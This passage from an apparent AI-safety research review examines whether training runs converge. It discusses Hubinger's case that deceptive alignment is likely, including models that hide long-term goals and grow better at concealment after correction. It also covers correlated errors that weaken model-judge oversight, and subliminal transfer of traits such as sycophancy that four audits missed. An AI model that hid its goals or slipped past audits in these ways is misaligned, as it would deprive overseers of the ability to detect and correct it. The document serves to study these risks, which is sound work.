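Hubinger considers the third route, deception, the shortest. Once a model has taken it, training puts little pressure on its goal to change, because any long-term goal leads to the same behaviour during training. If so, ten runs could all produce deceptive models, each with a different goal left over from accidents early in training. The models would get the same test results until they had a chance to act on those goals.

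If path dependence is low, training finds the simplest solution that works. Hubinger divides a model into knowledge of the world, a way of planning and a goal. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning, so only the length of the goal's description differs. In the usual form of a simplicity bias, each extra bit of description halves the probability of a solution. If the shortest deceptive model takes $K_D$ bits and the shortest aligned one $K_A$, then

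$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{aligned})} = 2^{\,K_A - K_D}$$

An internally aligned model has to contain a full description of what the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one has to contain a correct pointer to it. Both get longer as the developers' aims get more complicated. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the simplest. If an aligned model took 10 more bits to describe than a deceptive one, deception would be about a thousand times as likely as alignment. Hubinger doesn't know how large the difference is, but thinks developers might overcome 10 bits with a fairly simple change to training, whereas 10,000 bits would require a fundamentally different method.

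A bias towards fast computation would favour the aligned models, because a deceptive model has to work out each time that behaving well serves its goal. Hubinger doubts this will help. In an experiment with translation models, the smallest ones that could fit the training data performed worst on new data, so developers have good reason not to favour minimal computation.

In the low-path-dependence scenario, training runs could produce nearly identical models that are all deceptive, so training more models and comparing their behaviour wouldn't reveal the deception.

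### How much of the argument holds up

In 2022, Hubinger thought high and low path dependence were both plausible and leaned slightly towards low. The evidence for high path dependence included the BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, while the evidence for low included grokking, in which a small network does badly on arithmetic for a long time and then learns an exact method. But an audience member reported that grokking stopped when weight decay was switched off, which suggests that convergence can depend on a single training setting.

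A comment on the talk disputes the simplicity calculation on the grounds that a deceptive model must also represent what the developers want in order to imitate an aligned one. An aligned model could use that same representation as its goal, so its description would be hardly any longer than the deceptive model's. The disagreement is about how many bits it takes to pick out "what the developers want" from everything else a model knows, compared with picking out "coins", and nobody has measured this.

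The commenter also doubts that a model's understanding of its developers' aims would improve much faster than its goals. Training improves that understanding largely because the model uses it as a target, so the two should improve together. Long-term goals may also be harder to form than Hubinger assumes, since the model must first be able to plan over long periods.

Hubinger put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by deceptive alignment at 60%. Another participant, who put the risk from all forms of misalignment at about 20% this century, called Hubinger's estimate "quite implausible". A later commenter who reviewed the predictions took models' growing awareness of being tested as support for the claim that they learn about their own situation, but pointed out that the analysis leaves out two features of current models. They are first trained on human-written text, which shapes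 their goals before any later training, and they often reason in words before answering, which auditors can read. It is still an open question whether a model can reliably hide deceptive reasoning in those words.

Runs can also agree on a bad solution without any deception, whenever several solutions pass the developer's tests and training consistently produces a bad one. Hubinger gives a harmless example in which every blue object in the training images has one shape and every red object has another, and the classifier always learns to sort by colour. A developer who wanted it to sort by shape would get the wrong classifier every time, and comparing runs wouldn't reveal the problem because they would all agree.

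### Failures in every deployment at once

Suppose ten companies each deploy a model, and an attack has a 10% chance of working on any one of them. On average it works on one model, whether or not the models are alike. If they fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they are identical, there is a 10% chance that all ten fail and a 90% chance that none does. In general, for $N$ models with a failure probability of $p$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the number of failures has a variance of

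$$N p(1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

which rises here from 0.9 for independent models to 9 for identical ones. Identical models are safer against someone who needs to break only one of the ten. Independent models are safer when the deployments back one another up, or when society could cope with one failure but not ten.

Different models also give a developer something to switch to. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study the Rashomon set, which contains all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Let $L(f)$ be the error rate of model $f$ on inputs that an attacker has altered to fool model $\hat f$, and let $H(f,\hat f)$ be the share of those inputs on which the two models disagree. Then

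$$|L(f) - L(\hat f)| \le H(f,\hat f)$$

If an attack makes one model fail on 90% of the inputs and a second model disagrees with the first on only 5%, the second must fail on at least 85%. Disagreement is necessary for protection but doesn't guarantee it, because the models have to disagree on inputs where the attack makes the first one fail. In experiments with small decision trees, the trees whose predictions differed most from the attacked tree's usually resisted the attack best.

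This protection also reduces privacy. Hsu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the training data from up to 200 trees, and the reconstruction was more accurate when the trees differed more. Their experiments covered only small models, so the size of either effect in language models is unknown.

Rerunning a training recipe probably gives a language model only modest protection against jailbreaks. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, most of the prompts that nearly always got past one model worked equally well on a separately pretrained one.

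Even models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even when those models had different developers and architectures.

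Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms and random rankings, 0.3% of applicants ($0.75^{20}$) would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied set, around 20% got none. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none.

Algorithmic monoculture is the spread of a single algorithm through a whole field. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual objection to it is mistaken, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one however firms choose. That is a good reply about hiring, but it doesn't extend to safety failures, because the number of harmful answers isn't fixed. When one model explains how to make a weapon, other models don't become less likely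 to do so.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. They describe a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which each of two firms does better by using a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own, but together they hire worse candidates than if both had used their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this loss to correlated failures. Companies that all build on the most reliable base model could be in the same position. Hedden and Raghavan note that the loss is usually modest and a shared system can avoid it by combining many algorithms. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, such a combination did better than separate algorithms or a single ordinary one.

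The objection they find most compelling concerns exploration. In another simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options and always took the one that had done better so far. If the better option had a streak of bad luck, everyone who could see those results abandoned it. Splitting people into groups that didn't share results made society more likely to identify the better option. A developer whose runs all agree has a similar problem, since it never sees the other solutions its recipe could have produced, and one of those might have been safer.

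### Models as checks on one another

Developers increasingly use one model to grade or supervise another, which works only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge marks an answer as correct whenever it matches the judge's own. The difference between a model's judged accuracy and its true accuracy is then

$$c\,P(\text{both wrong}) - P(\text{only the judge wrong})$$

where $c$ is how often the two give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If both are 80% accurate, make independent errors and have $c = 1/3$, the judged accuracy is about 65%. If the judge is an identical copy, it is 100%, because the judge approves every mistake. Kim and colleagues found that real judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models.

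To measure how alike two models' mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a score called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and every question has $m$ options, then

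$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, their chance-corrected score is 0.57. For two models that are each right only half the time, the same 85% agreement gives a score of 0.78, because they make far more errors and so have more chances to disagree. Cohen's kappa, which van der Wal and colleagues used to compare seeds, doesn't adjust for accuracy in this way.

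Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The more a model's mistakes resembled a judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since better models resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

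A model is also less useful as a teacher when it is similar to its student. In weak-to-strong training, a large model is trained on labels from a smaller, weaker one and can outperform it. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students improved more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy. Part of the improvement came from knowledge that only the teacher had. The students correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right but the same large model got wrong when trained on correct labels.

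Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the models compared came from different developers. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests. To show that similarity causes worse oversight, someone would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

These experiments didn't compare runs of the same recipe, which probably make even poorer checks on one another because they share their data and architecture. A developer can use a checker from a different recipe and, as Kim and colleagues recommend, correct each judge's bias with human-labelled answers. But a developer whose runs agree completely loses an easily obtained warning sign, the disagreement that Banerjee and colleagues used to pick out cases for human review.

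### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Starting from the same weights is the easiest way to make runs agree, but it may also let one run pass traits to another. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers produce the effect. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

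A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. If $J$ describes how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A student that learns to match those outputs by reducing the squared error takes a first step in the direction $d = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,\Delta$, and

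$$d\cdot\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Whatever the inputs are about, the step can move the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, but never away. This guarantee would not hold if the student started from different weights than the teacher, because its outputs would already differ from the teacher's for unrelated reasons.

Experiments with small networks support this. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student to match some of the teacher's other outputs on random noise. With one kind of noise, the student recognised 82.5% of digits without having trained on any. Students whose teacher came from a different seed did no better than chance. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, varied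 how much of their starting weights the teacher and student shared. The student's accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the CKA similarity between its representations and the teacher's. When a student learned from several teachers at once, their hidden signals cancelled out, so variety among teachers may be a defence.

Convergence between training runs might let language models pass traits to each other even without a shared starting point. Madl made a teacher much more likely to produce the word "seven" and trained a student on the teacher's word probabilities, leaving "seven" out of the training loss. The student's probability of producing "seven" still rose from under 0.01% to about 50%. The preference passed through words such as "six" and "eight", whose output vectors resemble that of "seven", and it vanished when Madl removed that resemblance. Madl argues that separately trained models arrange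 their output vectors in much the same way, so a preference for a single word can pass between them without a shared starting point. However, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden traits passed much more weakly between different models than within one.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it depended on the size of the adapters used for fine-tuning and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. One student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but only to 12.9% with an empty one.

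Other results make it risky to dismiss the effect. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 training examples, and in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of the hidden trait rose from 2.0 with that many examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Madl trained all of the student's weights and still saw strong transfer, though with a different kind of training data. In Madl's work, sycophancy also transferred at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it.

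An auditor should therefore find out which models generated a run's training data, particularly if they descend from the same checkpoint as the student. Removing every mention of a trait from that data doesn't show that the student lacks the trait.

### When variation helps an auditor

One advantage of a shared flaw is that someone has to find it only once. Hedden and Raghavan argue this about hiring, where discrimination is easier to detect and remove if a single algorithm produces every outcome. A single change to training may also fix the flaw in every run. According to a comment on Hubinger's talk, for example, image classifiers rely on texture because developers train them on small random crops that cut objects' shapes apart, and classifiers trained on larger crops reliably learn shapes.

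A bad fix would carry over between runs as well as a good one. Hubinger expects that if developers catch a deceptive model and train it on the example that exposed it, the model will mostly get better at hiding its deception. Models from runs that agree would then all pass the test that one of them had failed, so developers should check a fix with a test they didn't use in training.

An invented example shows when variation between runs helps. A developer trains ten models, and an auditor tests three. The test detects the flaw in half of the cases where it is present. If the auditor finds the flaw, the developer corrects the recipe and releases none of the ten; otherwise it releases them all. When runs are alike, either all ten have the flaw or none does, and the test gives the same result on each. When runs are different, each has the flaw independently, and the test catches or misses it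 independently too. The table gives the average number of flawed models released, with the chance of releasing at least one in brackets:

| | Runs alike | Runs different |
|---|---|---|
| Common flaw (50% chance per run) | 2.5 (25%) | 1.9 (42%) |
| Rare flaw (2% chance per run) | 0.10 (1%) | 0.17 (15%) |

Variation between runs lowers the average number of flawed releases when the flaw is common, because the auditor gets three separate chances to catch it. It raises that number when the flaw is rare, because the flawed run is probably one of the seven that nobody tested. The averages are equal when each run has about a one-in-three chance of the flaw. With a perfect test, it is better in both rows for runs to be alike, since one clean result shows that all ten are free of the flaw. The averages don't show that when runs are alike and the test misses the flaw, all ten released models have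 it.

The best use of further testing depends on whether the runs are alike. If they are, giving the other seven models the same test adds nothing, while a second test with independent blind spots halves the average number of flawed releases. If the runs are different and the flaw is rare, a second test on the same three models reduces that average only from 0.17 to 0.15, while giving all ten models the original test reduces it to 0.09.
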